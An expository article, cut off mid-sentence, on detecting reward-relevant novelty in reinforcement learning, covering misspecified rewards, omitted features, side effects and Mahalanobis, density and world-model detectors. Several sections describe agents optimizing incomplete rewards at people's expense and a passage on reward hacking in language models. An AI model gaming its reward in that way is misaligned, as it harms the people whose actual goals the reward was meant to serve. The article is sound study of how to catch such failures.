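# Detecting Reward-Relevant Novelty: Raw Observations, Learned Features and Reward Features

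## Novelty scores, designed rewards and the choice of features

Novelty detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from the data a system learned from. Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. The program keeps maximizing those rewards even in situations that their designers didn't anticipate, and a novelty detector might help detect when the rewards are no longer reliable.

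The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is what it acts on. The environment's state is its full condition at a given moment. The agent usually receives only a partial observation of that state, such as a camera image or a row of sensor readings. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual loop, in which the agent uses each observation to update an internal summary of what has happened so far, a policy turns that summary into an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. In simple problems the observation reveals the entire state, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) can define a policy as a mapping from states to actions. The reward is a number that depends on the state and the action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, and in this sense the reward function defines the agent's goal.

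The designer writes or trains that function, called the designed reward, and the agent optimizes it. The intended reward would express what the designer wants, including in situations the designer did not consider. Nobody has written down the intended reward, so the designer can only check whether the two rewards seem to agree on the cases at hand.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She trains a classifier on the terrain she expects, lawns and dirt paths, and bases the reward on the classifier's output. When the robot reaches lava, the classifier returns a meaningless label, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. The optimization works throughout. This is an example of the general failure Murphy describes, in which the agent maximizes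 a misspecified reward and the user does not get what they wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes treating the designed reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted.

Lava is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. Most shifts are more ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, a sensor whose mounting has begun to vibrate, and a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. The literature divides shifts into covariate shifts, which are roughly new appearances, and semantic shifts, which are roughly new kinds of thing, but this division doesn't take reward into account.

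An agent deciding whether to trust its reward needs to look for reward-relevant shifts, which are changes that alter the intended reward or make the designed reward a bad guide to it. Dusk is a shift for a delivery robot that has only worked by day. But if its parcels are worth as much at dusk as at noon, and its wheels do the same damage to lawns, the robot has no reason to stop. A robot that stopped for every change would deliver very little, and its owners would probably turn off its novelty detector.

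### The parts of a detector

A novelty detector consists of a representation, a novelty score and a threshold. The representation is a function that turns an observation into a list of numbers, called features. These may be the raw pixels, the activations of a neural network layer, or a few quantities measured from the scene. The novelty score is a single number that measures how far those features lie from the features of the training data. When the score exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the observation as novel.

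The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures distance in units of the training spread. With a single feature it just counts standard deviations from the mean: if the ground in training averaged 25 °C with a standard deviation of 10, ground at 55 °C lies 3 units out. With several features the squared distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

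where z is the list of features for the new observation, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and the degree to which each pair rises and falls together. If the features do not correlate, and the designer has rescaled each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula shrinks to a sum of squares.

Correlations between features change the score in a sensible way. Suppose brightness and ground heat had a correlation of 0.6 in training, because sunlit ground is warm. Ground 3 units hotter than usual under ordinary light then scores about 14, up from 9 without the correlation. If the light is also 3 units brighter than usual, the score is about 11, down from 18. The unfamiliar combination scores higher than the familiar one, even though fewer features have moved. The inverse of Σ can be unstable, so *OOD-RL-Bench*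 (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors in reinforcement learning, adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to stabilize it.

If the training features follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature, and the threshold can be calculated from it. A designer who will accept an alarm on 2.5% of ordinary observations can look up the threshold in a table such as *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions*. It is 5.02 for one feature, 7.38 for two, 9.35 for three and 20.48 for ten.

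Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector of this kind for agents that play Atari games. They took the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer, reduced it to fewer dimensions, and fitted a separate mean and covariance for each action. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of these clusters, and the threshold is the chi-squared cut-off. They also tried a robust version, which fits the mean and covariance to the most tightly packed subset of the data, because a few stray points can distort both estimates.

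### A delivery robot at dusk and on hot ground

Scores and thresholds have textbook recipes. The representation has none, and a small example shows how much hangs on it.

A delivery robot measures the brightness, greenness and heat of the ground ahead. Each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, and the three are uncorrelated. The designer wanted the robot to stay off lawns, so the designed reward uses only greenness. The designer did not consider that ground might be hot enough to damage the battery, and no ground in training was that hot. Heat is an omitted feature because the intended reward depends on it but the designed reward leaves it out. Brightness is a nuisance feature because it does not affect the intended reward.

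One day, dusk shifts brightness by 4 units and does no harm, and on another day, dangerously hot ground shifts heat by 3 units. The other features stay at their averages in both cases.

| Features in the representation | D² at dusk | D² on hot ground | Cut-off at 2.5% false alarms | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, greenness, heat | 16 | 9 | 9.35 | Dusk only |
| Greenness | 0 | 0 | 5.02 | Neither |
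| Greenness, heat | 0 | 9 | 7.38 | Hot ground only |

With all three features, the detector gets both cases wrong. Moving the threshold does not fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag hot ground, which scores 9, also flags dusk, which scores 16. The scores are correct, since dusk is further from the training data than hot ground, but the detector has no information showing that the extra distance is irrelevant to reward.

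Extra features also make it harder to detect a change in the one that matters. Heat alone would score 9, well above the one-feature cut-off of 5.02. Among ten features, it would have to shift by more than 4.5 units to trigger the alarm.

Measuring novelty by greenness alone removes both the false alarm at dusk and the true alarm on hot ground. The choice seems principled because greenness is the only one of the three features that the designed reward depends on.

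A detector that uses both greenness and heat gives the right answer both times. But somebody had to know that heat matters, and a designer who knew that could have put heat in the reward to begin with. This objection isn't quite decisive, because it takes less knowledge to suspect that heat might matter than to say how many points to subtract per degree. A designer could therefore, in principle, list more features for the detector than for the reward. The designer would still need a way to choose those features and to leave out brightness.

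### Ranking and false alarms

Experiments with detectors mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures only how well the detector ranks cases.

AUROC depends heavily on what the experimenter counts as positive, so a detector can score high at detecting change and still fail completely to pick out the change that matters. If dusk and hot ground are the positives and ordinary moments from training are the negatives, the robot's three-feature detector has an AUROC above 0.98. If hot ground is the positive and dusk is the negative, the same detector has an AUROC of 0, because it always gives dusk a score of 16 and hot ground a score of 9. On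 that second comparison, a detector that uses only greenness gets 0.5, and one that uses greenness and heat gets 1.

Mittag and colleagues use the first kind of count, treating every injected fault as a positive. They tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. Mahalanobis distance is a standard detector but not necessarily the best. Its AUROC averaged 0.649, reaching 0.981 when the sensor readings jumped abruptly to a new range but falling much lower on subtler faults.

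Their results also show why a detector that is good at scoring faulty moments above clean ones can still be slow to raise an alarm. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the next state with a set of learned models and scores the prediction error. It took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data and few faulty moments exceeded that. A more practical measure is the false-positive rate at a given detection rate, meaning the share of clean moments the detector flags when it is set to catch a given share of faulty ones. To catch 95% of faulty moments, the Mahalanobis detector had to flag 74% of clean ones as well. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers write their requirements in this form, since nobody can test a demand for "a robust detector".

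At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, a robot that takes one reading a second would sound an alarm about every 40 seconds when nothing is wrong. Lowering the rate to 1% raises the cut-off for two features to 9.21, so the robot would miss hot ground, which scores 9, even with the right features.

### Which changes deserve an alarm

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, raise the question of whether a noticeable change that leaves task performance alone should count as novelty at all. Their answer is to cross the kinds of novelty with regret, the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best action available. They illustrate it with CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. An agent that assumed the wrong gravity or the wrong pole length balanced the pole as well as before. When a sideways force that it did not know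 about pushed the cart, its performance fell. (Their "nuisance novelty" has nothing to do with nuisance features: it names cases where regret in the world and regret in the observations disagree.)

This kind of regret takes the loss as given. If the delivery robot's loss comes from its designed reward, driving over hot ground causes no regret. Separating the designed reward from the intended reward gives a different table, which classifies changes by their effect on the intended reward and their effect on the designed reward's inputs.

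| | Inputs of the designed reward change | Inputs of the designed reward stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward changes | A bed of young lettuce, greener than any lawn in training | Dangerously hot ground (the omitted-feature cell) |
| Intended reward stays the same | A path with bright green paint on it | Dusk |

The robot should carry on both at dusk and on the painted path, but the designed reward treats paint as lawn and sends it the long way round. The intended reward has not changed, but the designed reward no longer tracks it well, so this is a reward-relevant shift by the definition above. A person who heard the alarm could tell the robot that paint is harmless. With the lettuce, the designed reward moves in the right direction, but the robot still has good reason to doubt it, because it is extrapolating beyond any greenness the designer checked and crushing lettuce may be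 much worse than flattening grass.

A detector can find the paint and the lettuce by monitoring only the designed reward's inputs. The omitted-feature cell is the hard one because this method fails there. The robot computes the same reward on hot ground as on any other bare path, so the detector can catch the heat only by measuring something the designed reward ignores. A robot's sensors supply many such quantities, and most of them are probably irrelevant to the true reward, as brightness is, while few matter as heat does.

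The cell a change falls into also depends on what the designed reward takes as input. Lava disturbs the raw sensor readings, so if the reward is a function of those readings, lava is in the same cell as the lettuce, and a detector on the reward's inputs has a fair chance of catching it. If the reward instead depends only on the classifier's label, and the classifier labels the lava as dirt, then the reward's input is "dirt", as it was thousands of times in training, and the lava is in the omitted-feature cell.

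## Why harm appears in features the reward omits

An agent that optimizes an incomplete reward tends to give up whatever the reward leaves out. Designers therefore have reason to expect harm in the omitted-feature cell, rather than ignore the cell on the assumption that cases like the hot ground in the delivery robot's path are rare bad luck.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls such harm a negative side effect. In its example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. A penalty for broken vases would not protect the electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the room that the robot can damage. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause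 a major disruption for a tiny gain in reward. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since they disrupt a status quo that may reflect what people want.

### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something that a person values. The intended reward U rises with every attribute. The designed reward depends on only J of them (J < L) and rises with each. The remaining attributes are the omitted features.

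The possible states s are those that satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C increases with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of a shared budget, such as money or attention. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The agent can change the state in any way that stays within the budget and makes the designed reward approach its highest possible value.

By Theorem 1, if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. For the proof, suppose the state has converged but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the designed reward unchanged and frees some of the budget. Using the freed budget to raise an attribute that the designed reward includes then increases that reward. The original state therefore wasn't optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had finished optimizing.

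### A worked case: recommending content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the intended reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the finite attention of users and space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

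Suppose the lower bounds are zero and the site starts out diverse and healthy but earns little. Every state in the table uses the full budget.

| State | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Designed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

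Both rewards rise until the site reaches the balanced state, which is the best state possible. After that, the designed reward keeps rising while the intended reward falls, and the site ends up worse than it started. The last step has the worst trade-off, because the agent gives up two units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of revenue and quality.

The agent's trades get worse because squaring makes each extra unit of an attribute use more of the budget than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it divided by the amount of budget that increase uses. In the late state, the sensitivity of diversity is seven times that of revenue, so a person would put the budget toward diversity. The agent puts it toward revenue instead, because its reward gives diversity no value. In their simulations, every choice of two attributes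 for the designed reward eventually left the site worse off than at the start.

### When a loss is guaranteed

Theorem 1 alone does not prove that anyone is worse off, since the extra revenue might outweigh what is lost. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of intended reward u, consider the set of states that fit the budget (ignoring the lower bounds) and are worth at least u. If this set is compact for every u, then optimizing any incomplete designed reward eventually drives the intended reward down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. A compact set is closed and bounded, so the condition roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs can both cause this.

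Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example to show how much the harm depends on the features' lower bounds. The intended reward is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the designed reward is happiness alone. With lower bounds of zero, the agent finishes at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. The total of 4.25 is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would drop to about −5.7.

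So Theorem 2 guarantees disaster only where an omitted attribute can fall far. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every intended reward with a worst possible value, although optimizing an incomplete reward can do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies an eventual loss relative to today. The balanced website meets this condition because it is worth 20, while the best possible state without diversity is worth 17.3. The starting website, worth 16, doesn't meet it but still ends at 14.1, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a loss. A designer can probably judge it more easily than compactness, since it only requires judging whether losing all of some attribute would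 be worse than the present. Neither condition determines how soon the loss occurs.

### Novelty that the agent creates

A novelty detector can flag changes the agent causes, as well as changes in the world such as nightfall or a loose sensor. On the website, the users and the budget stay the same while the agent moves diversity from 7 to 0. If diversity averaged 7 in the training data with a standard deviation of 1, the final state has a squared distance of 49 on that feature alone, far above the one-feature cut-off of 5.02.

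A detector that measures only the designed reward's inputs would also raise an alarm, but it would do so in the balanced state, when everything is going well. Assuming the same spread around its starting value of 1, revenue is already 4 standard deviations away in that state. If the designers decide that the alarm was false and refit the detector to data from the late state, it raises no alarm when diversity and well-being then fall from 1 to 0, because revenue moves by only 0.07.

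An agent can also create novelty without altering its environment, simply by choosing where to go. If the delivery robot's reward penalizes grass and delay, training will favor fast, bare surfaces such as asphalt, which may be the hottest ground in town on a summer afternoon. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a similar effect in language models. Early in training, the designed reward tracks real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the designed reward no longer reliably indicates quality. A detector fitted to an early policy's behavior may therefore face unfamiliar inputs as soon as the policy improves, even if the environment never changes.

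### Where the argument weakens

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on attributes competing for resources. If lowering an omitted attribute frees nothing that the agent can use, the agent has no reason to lower it. Weather or accidents may still lower it, but optimization won't do so systematically. Some attributes support each other. For example, users who are miserable enough to leave a website bring in no revenue, so an agent that maximizes revenue has some reason to keep them content. Neth warns that such correlations can vanish under optimization pressure. Events outside the agent's control might also keep an omitted attribute above its minimum, though Neth thinks it unwise to rely on them.

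Weak optimization is much less dangerous, as the balanced row of the table suggests. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study conditions under which random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer gives about the intended reward, some designed reward with some limited amount of optimization does better than a policy chosen with no information. In practice, engineers limit optimization by stopping training early or by keeping the agent close to a known policy. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse. Somebody has to notice when that happens, and a detector that measured the omitted features could help.

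In the model, every attribute has value by definition, but real environments contain many features that don't matter. The proof of Theorem 1 never uses the intended reward, so it also applies to a feature that nobody values but that takes up part of the budget. For example, a website that maximizes revenue may remove the empty margins from its pages as well as the diversity from its recommendations. Optimization thus makes nuisance features novel by the same mechanism as valued features that the reward omits, so an extreme value is not in itself evidence of harm.

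### Errors other than omission

A reward can include every attribute people value and still lead to harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study designed rewards that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it sacrifices satisfaction completely. They consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Some designed reward of this kind leads to an outcome worth η or less to people if and only if at least one of these states is worth η or less to them.

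On the recommendation website, the worst such state puts the entire budget into one attribute and is worth 10. A designed reward that weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other three attributes leads to a state worth about 10.3, less than the 14.1 that results from omitting two attributes. Harm from this weighting is easier to detect because it appears in the reward's inputs.

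Cross and colleagues also prove that a designed reward can pass a test against the intended reward and still lead to the worst possible outcome. The test requires the two rewards to match closely on some share of sampled states. The result holds however close the match must be and however large the share, as long as it is less than all of them. The proof adds a narrow spike of reward at the worst state, and it shows only that such rewards exist. Cross and colleagues call the construction unnatural and do not estimate how often training would produce anything like it.

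Marklund and colleagues address the same difficulty by deriving the minimum number of bits of information that a designed reward must contain about the intended one for a highly capable agent to optimize it safely. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. They argue that the product is prohibitively large in complex environments, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that runs an electricity grid's software.

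This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 for optimizing an arbitrary reward, and a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any given outcome, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The main theorem also assumes that the agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, which is rarely true. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large.

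*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the economics of incentives to reach a conclusion close to Theorem 1. Under five axioms, an optimized agent puts too little effort into the dimensions of quality that its evaluation does not cover. The paper also derives an index that predicts, before deployment, the size and direction of the distortion on each dimension. The index could show designers which dimensions a detector should monitor, although someone would presumably have to list the dimensions first.

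Another kind of error puts too much into the reward, and it can cause harm without any novelty. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes an environment with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually waits there a long time. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. Moving through all three states then earns about 0.97 per step. If the designed reward wrongly gives the stepping stone 5 points, the agent maximizes that reward by staying there forever, which earns −1 per step under the intended reward. Similarly, in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder that it was supposed to use on the way to a key. A detector that scores one observation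 at a time would not flag the ladder, because the agent had seen it throughout training.

### Holding the omitted features still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent could keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen designed reward would be an equal gain in the intended reward. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes. A common substitute is to penalize change in general, but Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for any departure from the initial state would also resist natural changes and people's actions. It is better to penalize departures from what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

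*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) presents a method for avoiding side effects without listing what to protect. The method penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a randomly generated goal, on the idea that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue other goals will do less damage. A single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in the paper's simulated environments.

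Penalties on change face the same choice of representation as novelty detectors. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents, includes one in which the agent must push a box without causing irreversible side effects. The paper describes a proposal to measure an agent's impact as the difference in a large number of variables, and warns that the results are likely to depend on the designer's choice of variables and of how to measure distance between states. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which may count as constant or constantly changing. A penalty based on the positions of the blades would register a change at every moment, while one based on the fan's speed would register none.

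## Novelty measured in raw observations

The simplest option is to measure novelty on the observation itself (the camera's pixels or the sensors' readings) without choosing features. The advantage is that an observation holds at least as much information as any features computed from it, so it includes features a designer might omit, as long as some sensor records them. If the delivery robot carries a heat sensor, for example, the raw readings include the heat of the ground, whether or not anyone thought heat would matter. However, the raw readings also include every nuisance feature that the sensors record.

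### Density models and reconstruction error

Mahalanobis distance suits a few readings that are roughly Gaussian, but photographs are far from Gaussian. For images, designers usually train a generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new examples. Many of these models can also compute a probability density for an existing image, called its likelihood, and an image with a low likelihood counts as novel.

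An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the image pixel by pixel and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum over all the pixels:

log p(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A normalizing flow such as Glow instead applies an invertible function f that turns the image x into numbers with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The log-likelihood of x is the log-density of f(x) under that distribution, plus a correction for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

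Reconstruction methods compress an image, or add noise to it, and have a network restore the original. The network is better at restoring images similar to those it was trained on, so the difference between the original and the restored version serves as the novelty score.

Raw observations work best for detecting changes in the sensor. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on copies with 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Models that kept the image's full dimensions and fine detail did best. A flow that predicts fine detail from the coarse image averaged an AUROC of 0.749, and 0.817 on the worst damage. A model designed to focus on the picture's content averaged only 0.572. None of these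 detectors required information about how the images would be used, so a designer can apply them without knowing what the reward has left out. A failing camera can also be reward-relevant, since it corrupts any reward computed from the image.

### The surprise of a world model

A detector that scores one image at a time will miss a door that looks normal but no longer opens. To catch changes in how the world behaves, a detector must compare what happens with a prediction. A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from the agent's history and actions, and its error is often called surprise. The best detector in Mittag and colleagues' LunarLander tests was of this general kind.

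In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) built a detector on DreamerV2, a world model that summarizes the past as h and encodes the current image x in a compact latent state z. The model produces one distribution for z from the history alone and another from the history and the image together. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. If the model could already predict the image from the history, adding the image changes the distribution little, so the surprise is small.

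Most detectors need a threshold at this point, and choosing one takes some idea of how large the novelties will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive theirs from the model, raising an alarm when this inequality fails:

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

Here h₀ is an empty history, and the left side is the surprise. The right side is how much closer the model gets to its full estimate of z with the image alone than with neither image nor history. In a well-trained model under normal conditions, the surprise stays below that gain. The rule is approximate, and because KL divergence is not a true distance, the inequality can fail even without novelty.

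This score is computed in a latent space rather than on pixels. But DreamerV2 trains its latent state to reconstruct the whole image as well as to predict reward, which encourages it to keep details unrelated to reward. For comparison, Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested two other detectors. PP-Mare turns both estimates of z back into images and averages the difference over the pixels. RIQN, an older method, uses an ensemble of models that predicts each feature separately.

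They trained agents in MiniGrid (small rooms on a grid), four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. Then they changed the environment and let the agents carry on without retraining. With no change, the KL rule gave false alarms at most 1% of the time in every environment, while RIQN averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in the Control Suite. Some of the KL rule's results on changed environments were:

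| Environment | Change | Average delay (steps) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Freeway | Cars turn black | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| SeaQuest | Player gets unlimited oxygen | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| MiniGrid | Lava appears around the goal | 0.11 | 0.732 |
| Boxing | One of the agent's arms stops working | 52.6 | 0.708 |
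| Quadruped | Joints become much more damped | 112.9 | 0.507 |

The detector is good at finding changes but much less convincing as a guide to which ones matter. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road, and the color of the cars has no effect on the score. The detector flagged black cars as fast as invisible ones. When Zollicoffer and colleagues applied a version of the rule to a transformer-based world model, black cars were the easiest of the three Freeway changes to detect, with an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.771 for invisible cars and 0.681 for cars frozen in place. Unlimited oxygen, which can only help the player, set off an immediate alarm. Lava, the change closest to a reward-relevant shift, had the lowest AUROC of the five MiniGrid changes.

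They aimed to detect every lasting change, so detecting the black cars is a success by that standard. An agent that plays from pixels might also play worse against cars of a color it has never seen. That would be a reason to doubt its policy, but not its reward.

World models can also flag things that haven't changed. In one MiniGrid test, the goal stopped working, but the detector often flagged views through an open door that the agent had little reason to look at in training. Its accuracy was 0.49, and training the agent from both sides of the room raised it to 0.91.

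### Large areas outweigh important objects

A score that sums contributions from every pixel gives more weight to changes that cover more pixels. Suppose the delivery robot's camera has 10,000 pixels and, for simplicity, they vary independently. Dusk darkens each pixel by half a standard deviation, which adds 2,500 to the squared distance. A broken bottle that can ruin a tire covers 20 pixels and shifts each by 5 standard deviations, which adds 500, a fifth as much as dusk.

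Trained density models can also rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 color values in an image. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders had the same fault, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. An image of a single flat color scored 0.589, lower than any real photographs they tested. By this measure, images from a robot's camera with its lens covered would be among the least novel possible.

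In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced much of the fault to backgrounds. They trained a PixelCNN model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, which have more empty black space around them. Black pixels surrounded by other black pixels are easy to predict, so images with more of them tend to get higher likelihoods. The proportion of black pixels in an image correlated with its likelihood at 0.85. The detector's AUROC was 0.091, meaning it ranked a digit as more familiar than a piece of clothing about nine times in ten. A model of bacterial DNA had a similar problem, because its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence.

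Their remedy is to train a second model on copies of the data in which random changes have destroyed the objects but left the general background statistics. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the first model's cancels most of the background's contribution. The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 on clothing against digits, from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 on DNA. However, *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the clothing result with the published code. The method also removes whatever survives the random changes, even if it is relevant to reward, and a sheet of ice across the road might well count as background.

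Researchers have not settled why house numbers get such high likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues argued that they "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average colors but less variance, so they fall near the middle of the distribution, where density is high. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding a trace of noise to the house numbers. The noise pushed their likelihood below CIFAR-10's but raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so lower variance can't be the explanation.

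Lu and colleagues think the house numbers are one case of a wider tendency for networks to assign higher densities to simple images. Within the CIFAR-10 test set, they found that a range of networks gave higher densities to smooth, uncluttered pictures, and PixelCNN++'s ranking correlated at 0.90 with how well each picture compresses as a JPEG. They then retrained Glow on a single cluttered photograph, and it still ranked the test images much as before, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes the same tendency in image generators, whose highest-density pictures were blurry images and cartoons.

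This is a serious problem for a novelty detector, because its score is supposed to depend on the training data. If training on one photograph produces nearly the same ranking as training on fifty thousand, a low likelihood mostly indicates a complicated picture. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones helps somewhat. Viviers and colleagues combined a two-sided likelihood score with a two-sided score based on its gradient, which raised Glow's average AUROC on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 0.577 to 0.693. This makes blur and lens caps easier to catch, but a two-sided score still can't distinguish the departures that matter from those that don't.

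### Irrelevant features hide relevant ones

In the earlier robot example, extra features raised the cut-off, but every feature except the shifted one stayed at its average. Real readings fluctuate, so whether the detector catches hot ground depends partly on chance.

Suppose every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and hot ground raises the average heat reading by 3. With k features, the squared distance averages k on ordinary ground, with a standard deviation of √(2k), and k + 9 on hot ground. Adding features increases the random variation but not the difference of 9, so if the designer accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary readings, the detector misses more hot ground as k grows.

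| Features | Cut-off at 1% false alarms | Hot-ground readings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 6.63 | 66% |
| Heat, greenness | 9.21 | 55% |
| Heat, greenness and 100 irrelevant features | 138.1 | 5% |

These figures are calculated from the chi-squared and noncentral chi-squared distributions, not measured in an experiment. With 10,000 irrelevant features, the detector would flag about 1.2% of hot-ground readings, barely more than the share it flags on ordinary ground. With 102 features in total, heat would have to shift by about 6 instead of 3 for the detector to have an even chance of flagging it.

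None of the added features had unusual values here. This problem is separate from the false alarms at dusk, because it would remain even if the lighting never changed.

Two changes would make the heat easier to detect. The designer could test each feature separately, but with 102 tests, each needs a much stricter cut-off to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, and heat would then trigger an alarm on about 19% of hot-ground readings. Averaging ten consecutive readings before computing the distance would catch about 99%, provided that the noise is independent from one reading to the next. But the robot has to stay on the hot ground while it collects them, and averaging makes dusk stand out more too. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so 10,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent features. The calculation shows the direction of the effect, but its size on a real camera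 will vary.

### Density depends on the coordinates

It would be natural to blame all this on imperfect models and hope for better ones. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this would not be enough. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the units, and an invertible change of coordinates can stretch some regions and squeeze others. If f is the change of coordinates, then

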